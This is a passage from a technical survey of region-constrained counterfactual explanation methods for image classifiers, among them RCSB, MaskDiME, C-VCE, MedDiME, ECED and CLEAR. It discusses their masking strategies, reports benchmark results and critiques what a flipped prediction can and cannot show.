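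The same applies to a photograph of two cucumbers. RCSB turned one into a zucchini and left the other unchanged, and the prediction changed to "zucchini". The remaining cucumber was evidently not enough to keep the label. We cannot tell from this edit alone whether the classifier relied on the first cucumber, on both together, or on the balance between the two vegetables.

A flip also doesn't show that the region is necessary. Sobieski and colleagues drew two regions by hand on a photograph of a cat, one over the paws and one over the snout. Giving either region a tiger's colouring changed the prediction to "tiger", so neither region was necessary for the flip. Similarly, the prediction for an arctic fox changed to "red fox" after an edit to the ears and muzzle, and also after a separate edit to the paws and stomach.

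A flip also doesn't show which feature inside the region mattered. In a picture of several kinds of fruit, Sobieski and colleagues confined the edit to the lemons, and the classifier changed its prediction from "lemon" to "orange". They first described this as a reason to trust the model more, because making the lemons more orange changed the decision correctly. In the final paper they say only that the change is consistent with human intuition. The weaker wording is right, because an infill can alter colour, peel texture and shading together, and a mask cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels.

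Finally, the effect of an infill depends on what surrounds it. Sobieski and colleagues warn that a red eye on the edited bird may move the prediction only in combination with features already in the picture. Kelly and Chockler found such dependence in a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of its pixels on a blank background was enough for the classifier to label it "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, yet the classifier labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". An infill that is sufficient in one picture may therefore fail in another, even if the two look alike.

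### Testing what the original prediction needed

Kelly and Chockler directly test how the original prediction depends on a set of pixels $E$. If the prediction stays the same when everything outside $E$ is blanked, $E$ is sufficient for the original class. If the prediction changes when $E$ itself is blanked, $E$ is necessary, at least for this picture and this choice of blank value. They call a smallest set that passes both tests a complete explanation. Here "sufficient" refers to the original pixels and the original class, whereas an RCSB edit shows that new pixels are sufficient for a different class.

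Their results suggest why intuitions about "the" region behind a prediction can mislead: a small region can be enough for the label while much of the remaining image still affects the classifier's confidence. Averaged over three classifiers and three datasets, about 4% of an image was sufficient for the original class. But such a set may produce the right label with very little confidence. In a picture of a washbasin, confidence fell from 0.6 for the whole image to 0.04 for the sufficient set. To reproduce the original confidence, their tool needed about 53% of the image on average.

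The removal test can also give information that a guided edit does not. When Kelly and Chockler blanked out the complete explanation in a photograph of a colobus monkey, the classifier labelled the rest a guenon, another monkey. They conclude that the classifier used the animal's muzzle to determine the species. The blanking did not target any class, so it did not steer the classifier towards "guenon".

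Blank pixels are unlike anything in a normal photograph, however, so the classifier may be responding partly to the black patch. Another test would be to let the inpainting bridge fill the region without guidance and check whether the original prediction stays the same. The result would look more natural, but the bridge might restore the evidence by generating another zebra's head on the zebra's body. Sobieski and colleagues report neither test, so their experiments reveal little about what the original predictions depended on.

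### Controls for a guided edit

A user who wants to claim that the head matters more than other regions needs to know how often those regions would also have flipped the prediction. The simplest check is to draw perhaps 20 random regions with the same area as the head, run the sampler on each with the same settings, and count the flips. If 18 of them flip the prediction, the flip for the head is little evidence for the claim. Sobieski and colleagues tested random masks on a large scale, but they varied the area and reported only averages over all images. Those averages are a useful baseline, but they don't show whether a particular bird's head influences the prediction more than other parts of the same bird.

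Editing everything outside the region would be a stronger test. If the sampler can flip the prediction without changing the head, the head does not have to change. If it repeatedly fails, the head may be preventing the flip, although the sampler could also be at fault. RCSB's published version for ImageNet can't run this control properly, because either the region or the rest of the image always covers at least half of the image, which is more than the bridge can fill well. A user would have to test the area outside the region piece by piece. Sobieski and colleagues came closest to this control with their low-attribution regions, which covered only 10% of the image at a time.

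Running the sampler with several seeds would show how easily it finds an infill that flips the prediction. One success in 20 attempts would prove that such an infill exists, but 20 successes with the same visible change would be much stronger evidence of what the classifier generally responds to. Sobieski and colleagues ran two seeds on 256 images for each pair of classes. They measured only how different the resulting pictures looked and did not report whether the same images flipped both times.

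The size of the change matters too, because a large enough edit can flip nearly any prediction. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, build this into their definition of success. With $d$ a distance between images and $t$ a limit, an edit from $x$ to $x'$ succeeds only if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x') < t$$

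where $f$ here stands for the predicted class. Their method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan with a positive label. It takes the pixel values that sufficed for that label and moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards them, one step at a time, until the prediction flips. If no step works, it tries a larger rectangle. A clinician can choose the location, which makes it possible to test whether a change to one anatomical structure is sufficient.

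On 560 brain scans, their better variant flipped 85% of predictions within a perceptual distance of 0.25. On 277 images of skin lesions, it flipped 67% within a looser limit of 0.48. When they allowed larger changes to the skin images, several simpler or generative methods flipped more predictions than theirs. One of those methods pasted in the relevant pixels from another patient's image. In the examples it replaced the entire lesion, so such a flip shows only that the classifier gives a different answer for a different lesion.

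Sobieski and colleagues varied the area, the guidance scale and the starting time for whole sets of images, but they did not look for the smallest change that would flip the prediction for each image. Anyone using RCSB could do this by lowering the guidance scale until the prediction stops flipping, then comparing that threshold across regions. If editing the head flipped the prediction with very weak guidance, while editing equal areas elsewhere required strong guidance, that would be much better evidence than a single flip.

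Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues also object to generators in principle, because an edited image may reflect what the generator learned about realistic pictures as well as the classifier's decision boundary. The region constraint stops the generator from changing the surroundings, but the generator still shapes the infill. One check is to replace the region with the same part from a real image of the target class, for example a head with a head, as Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) do in *Making Heads or Tails*. If real bulbul heads also changed the prediction for the jay, the result would not depend on RCSB's guided infill. The swap can still leave visible seams, and a method that searches many images for a successful swap is also selecting its evidence. Sobieski and colleagues did not compare their infills with swaps from real images.

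To find which feature inside the region changed the prediction, a user has to change one property at a time. For the lemons, the user could shift the hue in an image editor and leave the texture and shading alone, much as Ha and Bender painted glasses onto portraits to confirm a shortcut. If this changed the prediction to "orange", the user would know that colour alone was sufficient in that picture, which the original edit could not show.

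## MaskDiME and masks that move during sampling

RCSB uses the same region at every sampling step. Guo and colleagues argue that this suits some edits badly, because the pixels that matter to the classifier change during the edit. A smile widens the mouth and lifts the cheeks, so a mask that fits a closed mouth becomes too small, while one large enough for the finished smile would let the sampler change unrelated skin. Their method, MaskDiME, published in February 2026, recomputes the region at every step from the classifier's gradient. It uses existing diffusion models and needs no additional training.

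### One sampling step

Like DiME, MaskDiME adds noise to the factual image $x$ up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule and denoises from there. It keeps two versions of the picture, the noisy image $z_t$ and a clean image $x_t$ for the classifier. At the start, $x_t$ is the factual image itself. Each step then does the following:

1. Run the classifier on $x_t$ and compute the gradient of the classification loss for the target class. Taking absolute values and averaging over the three colour channels gives one number per pixel.
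2. Mark the $k$ percent of pixels with the highest numbers. This is the mask for the noisy image, $M_t^z$.
3. Within that mask, keep only the fraction $\rho$ of pixels with the highest numbers. This is the mask for the clean image, $M_t^x$.
4. Dilate both masks with a 5-by-5 square.
5. Make a guided denoising step. The guidance uses DiME's full loss, which also penalises distance from the factual image, and multiplies its gradient by a strength $s$.
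6. Make RePaint's collage with $M_t^z$ as the mask, so that the factual image, noised to the same level, replaces the result outside it. This gives $z_{t-1}$.
7. Compute the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0^{(t-1)}$ from $z_{t-1}$ and add its difference from the factual image only inside the smaller mask:

$$x_{t-1} = x + M_t^x \odot \left(\hat{x}_0^{(t-1)} - x\right)$$

MaskDiME's map marks where a small change would most increase the target class's score, whereas RCSB's attribution map concerns the original prediction. Computing MaskDiME's map takes one backward pass through the classifier, compared with dozens for Integrated Gradients, so recomputing it at every step is practical. MaskDiME can also apply its masks from the first step. FastDiME can only do so from halfway through sampling because it computes its masks from pixel differences, which blur distorts in the early steps.

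As in RePaint, every pixel outside the last mask is an exact copy of the original, so a pixel loses its edit if it later drops out of the mask. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same group, makes all its updates at one fixed noise level, where such losses could interrupt a half-finished edit. Once a mask selects a pixel, FiRe therefore keeps that pixel open to editing.

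Guo and colleagues set $k$ to 5% for smiles and 10% for age, based on the typical extent of each attribute, and to 10% for all images other than faces. The shrinkage factor $\rho$ is 0.25 for CelebA-HQ and 0.5 elsewhere. They tuned $s$ by looking at the results, and set it to 8 for CelebA, 10 for CelebA-HQ, 14 for street scenes and 6.5 for ImageNet.

The region can be much larger than $k$, because dilation adds more area when the selected pixels are scattered. In a 128-by-128 portrait, 5% is 819 pixels. After dilation, the mask would cover about 6.5% of the picture if those pixels formed a compact square, and about 72% if they were scattered at random. Real gradient maps lie in between, so a user who wants to know how local an edit is should measure the dilated mask.

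### Why there are two masks

Guo and colleagues first used the same mask for both images and found that the classifier's gradient shrank during sampling. As $x_t$ gets closer to the target class, there is little classification loss left to reduce. The two distance terms then dominate the guidance and pull the image back towards the original.

With the smaller mask, $x_t$ contains only part of the edit, surrounded by original pixels. The classifier therefore gives the target class a lower probability than it would for the whole edit, so its gradient stays larger and the sampler keeps moving the image toward that class. On CelebA smiles, the second mask raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87 and left FID at 0.71. On CelebA-HQ, it raised COUT from 0.60 to 0.69, but FID worsened slightly, from 2.36 to 2.51.

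On CelebA, the version with equal masks already flipped every prediction, so the second mask makes edits stronger there without raising the success rate. The stronger edits also changed slightly more attributes, 2.78 on average against 2.66. Stronger edits are a questionable gain for a method that aims at minimal changes, though they may help with classifiers that are harder to flip.

### The smile ablation

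Guo and colleagues tested the parts of MaskDiME on CelebA smiles.

| Version | FID | Changed attributes (MNAC) | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 3.72 | 0.53 | 97.2 |
| One-step estimate, $s=1$, no mask | 95.76 | 6.15 | −0.16 | 55.2 |
| One-step estimate, $s=8$, no mask | 15.94 | 5.71 | 0.96 | 100.0 |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 2.98 | 0.70 | 99.7 |
| Moving masks, $\rho=1$ | 0.71 | 2.66 | 0.81 | 100.0 |
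| Moving masks, $\rho=0.5$ (MaskDiME) | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 | 100.0 |

Stronger guidance alone brings the flip rate to 100%. It also improves FID, because $s$ multiplies the distance terms as well as the classification term, so the image is also drawn more strongly towards the original. The images still have visible artefacts, but adding the masks removes most of them.

The main evidence for Guo and colleagues' objection is that FID falls from 4.21 with a fixed mask to 0.71 with moving ones. They describe the fixed mask only as a predefined area, and both its size and its position could affect the score. A larger area would leave fewer original pixels and so raise FID, whether or not it moved. Fixed masks can also do better than 4.21 on the same task, since the $\ell_1$ version of ACE has an FID of 1.27 and RCSB has one of 2.98. The ablation shows that moving masks work well in this sampler,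 but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the movement.

Guo and colleagues also made heatmaps of how strongly each sampling step changed each pixel of a face. With a mask from pixel differences, the changes were spread almost as widely as with no mask. The fixed mask produced an abnormal change near the corner of the mouth. With the moving masks, the changes gradually concentrated on the mouth and other areas involved in the expression. This looks more like a region narrowing than one following the cheeks as they rise, although the two can happen together.

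In the table, the unmasked version with strong guidance has the highest COUT despite its artefacts. Widening the mask also raises COUT on CelebA, from 0.67 with $k$ at 2.5% to 0.87 at 5% and 0.93 at 10%. A small region has a built-in advantage on this measure, but here a larger one evidently gives the guidance enough extra influence to outweigh it.

FID, in contrast, worsens from 0.63 at 2.5% to 0.82 at 10%. The effect is larger on CelebA-HQ, where FID for smiles is 1.95 at 2.5%, 2.51 at the chosen 5% and 4.54 at 10%. MaskDiME's lead there depends on this choice, because at 10% its FID is worse than that of RCSB (3.04) and the $\ell_1$ version of ACE (3.21).

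### Speed

Guo and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 CelebA portraits, editing smiles on one V100 graphics card.

| Method | Total time (seconds) | Peak graphics memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 35,034 | 962 |
| ACE $\ell_1$ | 7,413 | 12,543 |
| RCSB | 5,381 | 11,147 |
| FastDiME | 2,767 | 963 |
| MaskDiME | 1,147 | 965 |

MaskDiME takes just over a second per portrait and is 30.5 times faster than DiME. Most of the speedup comes from the one-step estimate, which FastDiME also uses. Much of the rest comes from stronger guidance. With $s=1$, MaskDiME took 2,359 seconds in total, about twice as long, because more edits failed at first and needed another attempt with a larger classification weight. The masks also save a little time, since the version without them took 1,301 seconds.

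### ImageNet and street scenes

The table compares MaskDiME with RCSB, at a region of 10%, on the three ImageNet pairs.

| Pair | Flip rate (%), MaskDiME | Flip rate (%), RCSB | FID, MaskDiME | FID, RCSB | S3, MaskDiME | S3, RCSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel, zebra | 99.7 | 94.7 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cheetah, cougar | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | 100.0 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 23.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

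MaskDiME's edits are at least as similar to the factual images as RCSB's, but they are less realistic by FID. Guo and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of ImageNet's many classes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RCSB edited the same kinds of animals. The generator is a more likely cause, because RCSB's FID for sorrel and zebra rose to at least 42.5 when an ordinary diffusion model, the kind MaskDiME uses, replaced its bridge. The size of the region also matters, since RCSB's FID for the cats is 41.1 with a 30% region, which is worse than MaskDiME's.

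Guo and colleagues describe another limitation that may contribute. With many classes, the classifier's gradients are noisy and spatially inconsistent, so the masks may cover the wrong areas. Noise would also scatter the selected pixels, and dilation could then spread the region over much of the image. Guo and colleagues suggest extracting the mask with a separate network, which would require more computation and be less flexible.

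ACE still produces more realistic images of street scenes. On 10,000 validation images from the driving dataset BDD100K, MaskDiME flipped 100% of predictions with an FID of 3.19 and an sFID of 7.85. The $\ell_1$ version of ACE flipped 99.9% with an FID of 1.02 and an sFID of 6.25. In the example that Guo and colleagues show, however, MaskDiME's edit is easier to understand because it changes the colour of the traffic light, while ACE makes scattered changes that barely alter the light.

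No dataset records the correct counterfactual for a given image and classifier. Guo and colleagues call this lack of ground truth a limitation of the whole field because it makes causal claims hard to check. Their claim that their masks find "causal regions" is therefore stronger than their evidence, which consists of gradients and a few heatmaps.

### A region that nobody chose in advance

A user of RCSB can choose the head as the region before sampling, so a failed edit would be evidence that changing the head isn't enough to change the classifier's prediction. MaskDiME doesn't allow this test because it places the region where the gradient is largest, and the user learns the location only afterwards. The user sets only the share of pixels, $k$, in advance, based on what they expect of the attribute, so a small region isn't evidence that the classifier relies on a small feature.

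A flip still shows that the new pixels inside the last mask are sufficient in that photograph, but MaskDiME chose the region while searching for a flip. Gradient ranking selects the pixels where a small change has the most effect, and these may also be the easiest to attack. Even random masks flipped most predictions in Sobieski and colleagues' tests, so MaskDiME's final region may be one of many that would have flipped the prediction.

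When the mask moves during sampling, the user doesn't commit to a region in advance, but can partly make up for this by treating the final mask as a hypothesis. The user can freeze that mask, give it to a fixed-region method, and compare it with random masks of the same area. If the mask marks a part that other photographs also show, such as the mouth, the user can name that part in advance for a new set of images.

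*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses moving masks based on smoothed pixel differences. To find alternative counterfactuals for the same image, it runs again and excludes the areas of earlier ones. This exclusion stays fixed throughout the new run. If the prediction flips again, an edit outside the first region can also flip it, which a single run of MaskDiME would not reveal.

### C-VCE, which edits through named concepts

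Other methods from 2026 also move their masks as the classifier's response changes. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its mask from Grad-CAM. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, which uses a gradient mask but steers the edit differently, through a concept layer inside the denoising network. This layer predicts named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses those predictions to denoise the image. If the user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, the network denoises as if the face were smiling.

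C-VCE works on a latent image, a compressed version that an encoder network makes from the photograph and a decoder turns back into pixels. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts $c'$ and once with the concepts it infers itself, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon^{(w)} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Oueslati and colleagues chose $w=3$ as the best balance between flipping the prediction and staying close to the original.

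To make its mask, C-VCE computes the gradient of the target concept's probability at the clean estimate, divides it by its largest absolute value and keeps the places where the result is above 0.1. The region's size can therefore vary between images, whereas MaskDiME always selects the same share of pixels before dilation. The published formula compares the signed gradient with the threshold, so it leaves out places where lowering a value would strengthen the concept. An implementation should probably take absolute values first, as MaskDiME does.

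The mask then decides which noise the sampler removes. With $x$ now standing for the latent factual image, the combined prediction is

$$\epsilon = M \odot \epsilon^{(w)} + (1-M)\odot \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The fraction is the forward formula solved for the noise, so it gives exactly the noise that separates $z_t$ from the original. Removing that noise leads back to the original outside the mask. Oueslati and colleagues needed the mask because this pull towards the original grows late in sampling and could otherwise erase the edit.

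On CelebA, they compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that also works on latent images. C-VCE changed pixels 31% less on average and had a slightly better sFID (11.42 against 11.65), but it flipped fewer predictions (97.9% against 99.8%). A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's edited portraits and 3.8% of L-DVCE's. They report no results for C-VCE without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

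The concept layer makes an edit easier to specify, but it is part of the generator, not of the classifier a user may want to explain. In the paper's diagram, an external classifier supplies the gradients for the mask, while the concept layer determines the new content. The edit therefore mainly shows what the generator has learned to associate with a smile.

Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's portraits, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the prediction in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. The researchers regard C-VCE's low rate as a strength because the method preserves the correlations in the training data. But it can be a weakness when explaining a classifier, since somebody may want to know how the classifier responds to an unusual combination. A user who sees C-VCE fail might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores beards on women.

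### MedDiME, which moves the mask to a compressed medical image

Medical images often need a higher resolution than the 128 or 256 pixels used in most of these experiments, and computation grows with the number of pixels. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts MaskDiME to run entirely on latent images. An encoder compresses each 512-by-512 image to a 64-by-64 grid with four values per cell, and the sampler edits that grid.

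MedDiME ranks cells by gradient at every step, as MaskDiME ranks pixels, but it uses one mask for both the noisy and the clean version. It selects 20% of the cells for skin photographs and 30% for chest X-rays, then dilates the mask by two cells on every side. Each cell corresponds to a square 8 pixels wide, so the margin is about 16 pixels. After dilation, even a compact region covers about 26% of a skin photograph and 37% of an X-ray, far more of the image than MaskDiME has to mask for a smile.

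MedDiME was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and over 40 times faster than DiME on an A100 graphics card, and it used about a seventh of MaskDiME's memory. It flipped 96.6% of predictions between melanomas and harmless moles, with an FID of 24.3, compared with 93.4% and 33.3 for MaskDiME. But its average pixel change was larger, at 0.050 against 0.039.

Zeng and colleagues also compared types of mask by adding or removing ruler markings in skin photographs. The average change in the classifier's confidence was 0.795 without a mask, 0.805 with a mask from pixel differences, 0.812 with a fixed mask and 0.843 with the moving gradient mask. But the fixed mask apparently had the best FID, at 26.3 against 28.5 for the moving one. These results support moving masks much less strongly than the CelebA ablation does. This may be because a ruler keeps its shape and place during the edit, while a smile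 changes the face around it. A user could reasonably choose a fixed mask for rigid objects and a moving mask for changes of expression or shape.

MedDiME trains a new classifier on latent images and uses its gradients. A hospital that wanted to explain an existing classifier for ordinary images would get explanations of the new classifier instead, which might rely on different features. The decoder also regenerates the whole picture from the edited latent image, so pixels outside the mask can differ slightly from the original even where the sampler left the latent image unchanged.

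## ECED and CLEAR, which confine edits in a compressed image space

MedDiME's decoder regenerates the whole picture, including the parts outside the mask. ECED and CLEAR also edit latent images. To preserve the parts outside the mask, ECED adjusts the decoder to each photograph before editing it, and CLEAR pastes the original pixels back at the end. Unlike MedDiME, both can explain an existing classifier, because they decode the latent image before passing it to the classifier.

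### Generating images on a compressed grid

Most of the data in a digital photograph describes fine detail that people hardly notice, yet a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, avoided this by first training an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, together called an autoencoder. The encoder reduces a photograph $x$ to a grid whose height and width are smaller by a factor $f$:

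$$z = E(x), \qquad D(z) \approx x$$

The diffusion model then learns to generate such grids. ECED and CLEAR use $f=8$ with four values per cell, which reduces a 256-by-256 photograph from 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers. Counterfactual methods don't get the full benefit of this reduction, because they also have to decode intermediate results to get the classifier's gradient.

Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2022), in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, edited part of a photograph according to a text prompt, using the same kind of collage as RePaint. Each edit took about 25 minutes. In *Blended Latent Diffusion*, Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022) made the method about ten times faster by moving the collage to latent images. The sampler shrinks the mask to the size of the latent grid and blends the edited and original parts on that grid at every step.

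### Two ways an edit leaks out of its region

This collage preserves the original pixels outside the region exactly in pixel space but not on a latent grid, partly because each latent cell affects many pixels. Each cell corresponds to a square of 64 pixels, so the edge of the mask can't follow a finer outline, and a thin region may almost disappear when the mask is scaled down to the grid. For thin regions, Avrahami and colleagues start with a wider mask and narrow it during sampling.

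A cell also affects pixels beyond its own square. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, changed single cells in the autoencoder of Flux, a recent image generator, and measured the effect on 256-pixel images. Half of the squared change lay within about 16 pixels of the cell, and 90% lay within 105 pixels. They describe the older Stable Diffusion autoencoders, the kind that ECED and CLEAR use, as more local, so the effect should spread less there.

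The second leak occurs even without an edit, because the decoder cannot reproduce the original exactly. Avrahami and colleagues found that the difference is often visible, especially in faces and text. According to *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026), the errors are larger for small and rare objects. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) reports that decoding shifts colours, and that the shift grows with each further pass through the autoencoder. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) adds that blended latent images can decode with a jump in colour, because the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct only complete images.

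These changes weaken an explanation if the classifier responds to them. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that detectors of AI-generated images do. After ordinary latent inpainting, a heatmap showed the detector responding across the whole image. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask, the response concentrated on the edited region. A bird classifier is probably less sensitive to such changes because it wasn't trained to find them, but this needs checking for each classifier.

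The simplest remedy is to paste the original pixels back into the decoded image outside the edited region. This preserves those pixels exactly, but the two parts may not match at the edge. Avrahami and colleagues tried it and found noticeable seams, so they preferred to fine-tune the decoder for each image to reproduce the original background and keep the edit. *Order within Chaos* (2026) warns that blending on the latent grid can leave seams too.

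### ECED, which tunes the decoder to the image

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced ECED, which confines its edits to a region of the image. ECED first finds this region with Score-CAM, an attribution method that combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each map by its influence on the class score. The resulting heatmap runs from 0 to 1, and the region contains every pixel above a threshold of $\xi = 0.5$. ECED computes the heatmap for the class originally predicted, so it edits the areas that supported that prediction.

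Next comes the background. Avrahami and colleagues tune the decoder after finishing an edit, but ECED makes dozens of intermediate edits for each photograph and would have to repeat the tuning every time. It therefore tunes once, before the first edit. For 500 steps it adjusts both the latent background $z^{\text{bg}}$ and the decoder's weights $\theta$ to minimise the error outside the region:

$$\min_{z^{\text{bg}},\,\theta}\ \left\lVert (1-M)\odot\left(x - D_\theta(z_0)\right)\right\rVert_{1.5}$$

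The blended latent image $z_0$ includes a trace of noise here, because the sampler will leave the same trace in the finished edit.

ECED then runs an attack similar to ACE's, but on the latent image and only inside the region. Each round has four steps:

1. Add noise to the latent image up to step 5 of a 50-step schedule.
2. Denoise it with Stable Diffusion, using a prompt such as "A photo of a zebra" and blending in the tuned background at every step.
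3. Decode the result, run the classifier on it, and compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the latent image.
4. Set this gradient to zero outside the region and update the latent image with the rest.

The denoising in the second step matters. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that following the gradient in an autoencoder's latent space, without a diffusion model, produced only imperceptible adversarial changes.

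Luu and colleagues prove that removing part of the gradient still leaves a useful direction. Let $u$ be the full gradient and $v$ the part inside the region. The angle between them satisfies

$$\cos\angle(u,v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

which is positive unless the gradient is zero throughout the region. If the region holds a quarter of the squared gradient, for example, the angle is 60 degrees. A small enough step along $v$ therefore reduces the loss, but the proof does not guarantee that the prediction will flip. A higher threshold shrinks the region and widens the angle, so flipping gets harder. On 100 random images, raising $\xi$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95% and raised COUT from 0.79 to 0.84. With the lower threshold, every edit reached the target class after about 40 rounds. With the higher one, the average edit got there only in the last few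 of 100.

They expect the extra rounds to produce larger, more meaningful changes inside the region, but they did not test ECED without the gradient removal. They also avoid the second, attack-resistant classifier that DVCE uses, because its features might hide those of the classifier under study. The text prompt raises a similar concern, because it also pushes the infill towards a zebra, using a generator trained on far more images than the classifier. Using five denoising steps limits the prompt's influence, but an edit with the prompt and no classifier gradient would show how large that influence is.

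### ECED's results

Luu and colleagues ran ECED on 512-pixel images for two ImageNet classifiers.

| Pair | Classifier | Flip rate (%) | FID | sFID | COUT | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sorrel | VGG-16 | 98.0 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| | ResNet50 | 98.5 | 63.1 | 97.8 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Cheetah, cougar | VGG-16 | 99.5 | 23.3 | 37.3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | ResNet50 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 76.6 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
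| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | VGG-16 | 100.0 | 27.4 | 53.5 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| | ResNet50 | 100.0 | 44.3 | 71.2 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the ResNet50, where the comparison with ACE is fair, ECED flipped more predictions for every pair. Its FID was much better for the cats and the big cats but only slightly better for zebras and sorrels (63.1 against 67.7 for ACE's $\ell_2$ version). Changing the classifier alone changed ECED's FID by a factor of 1.6 to 2, so figures from papers with different classifiers are hard to compare. In an extreme case, DVCE's FID for zebras and sorrels is 124.9 in this paper, where it explains a different classifier, and 33.1 in Sobieski and colleagues' tests.

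On CelebA-HQ, ECED's FID was 7.56 for smile and 12.4 for age, more than twice that of ACE's $\ell_1$ version (3.21 and 5.31). Luu and colleagues attribute the higher FID to how they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on faces. The decoder may also contribute, since it produces every pixel in the counterfactual, with no original pixels pasted back. ECED changed fewer attributes than ACE, 1.32 against 1.56 for smile and 0.84 against 1.53 for age. However, the two methods explained different face classifiers, and the paper gives no flip rates for ECED on faces.

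The tuned background still differs from the original. On 100 images, the mean squared error outside the region was 0.0050 after tuning and 0.0081 in the finished counterfactual. The latter corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.09, or about 23 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half that if they run from −1 to 1. Luu and colleagues describe the background as essentially unchanged to the eye. But the error grew by 60% during the attack, although ECED held the background cells fixed, so the edited cells probably affected pixels outside the region. If ECED flips the classifier's prediction, that therefore doesn't prove that changing the region alone was sufficient to flip it. A user can check by pasting the original background into the result and running the classifier again.

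ECED is also slow, at about 150 seconds per image, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE in the same paper.

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts the classifier's gradient to a few channels of an inner layer, which it treats as concepts, and to the places where each concept responds most. It confines only the guidance and does no blending or pasting, so pixels anywhere can still change. In *Concepts Guide and Explain Diffusion Visual Counterfactuals*, Motzkus and Schmid (2025) found that adding the spatial limits improved FID but slightly lowered the flip rate.

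### How CLEAR splits the classifier's guidance

CLEAR, by Zeng and colleagues, replaces the diffusion model with flow matching, a related kind of generator. During training, a latent image and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ form the two ends of a straight line, with noise at $t=0$ and the clean latent image at $t=1$. The network learns the velocity $v_t$, the direction in which a point on the line should move to become a clean image. CLEAR starts at $t=0.6$, with a mixture of 60% latent factual image $z^F$ and 40% noise, and takes 20 equal steps to $t=1$:

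$$z_{0.6} = 0.6\,z^F + 0.4\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = D\left(z_t + (1-t)\,v_t\right)$$

The second formula gives the clean-image estimate. Before running the classifier on this estimate, CLEAR pastes the original pixels around the current region so that only the infill can change the prediction. The gradient then gives a force $u_t$, the direction that most reduces the classification loss.

This force can point against the velocity, and simply adding the two may then damage the image. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* handles a similar conflict by comparing the gradient with the generator's own direction towards the target class, patch by patch, and discarding the patches that disagree. CLEAR instead removes only part of the force. It splits $u_t$ into a component along the velocity and a component at right angles to it:

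$$u_\parallel = \frac{u_t \cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert^2}\,v_t, \qquad u_\perp = u_t - u_\parallel$$

If $u_\parallel$ points the same way as the velocity, CLEAR keeps the whole force. Otherwise it weakens $u_\parallel$ according to the angle between force and velocity:

$$\beta = \min\left(1,\ \frac{-\cos(u_t,v_t)}{0.5}\right), \qquad \hat{u}_t = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel$$

When the angle is 120 degrees or more, $\beta$ is 1 and the opposing component disappears. CLEAR then multiplies $\hat{u}_t$ by a scale of at most 8 and adds the result to the velocity. It reduces the scale where necessary so that the scaled guidance is never longer than the velocity.

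A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the velocity be $v=(5,\,0)$ and the force $u=(-0.7,\,2.4)$, which has length 2.5. The opposing component is $(-0.7,\,0)$ and the perpendicular one is $(0,\,2.4)$. The cosine is −0.28, so $\beta = 0.56$ and CLEAR keeps 44% of the opposing component:

$$\hat{u} = (0,\,2.4) + 0.44\,(-0.7,\,0) = (-0.31,\,2.4)$$

This vector has a length of 2.42, so the limit on its length sets the scale to $5/2.42 = 2.07$, and the guided velocity is about $(4.4,\,5.0)$. Using the whole force would give $(3.6,\,4.8)$, which slows progress towards a clean image. Removing the opposing component completely would give $(5,\,5)$.

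Zeng and colleagues tested CLEAR on five tasks and found that it kept 83% to 89% of the opposing component. If these are plain averages of $1-\beta$, the angle between the force and the velocity was typically only 93 to 95 degrees. At such angles the correction changes the force by about 1%, so its benefit presumably comes from the rarer steps where the two conflict strongly. Their example pictures support this, because a few strong conflicts visibly changed the result while frequent weak ones hardly did.

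### CLEAR's region and its scores

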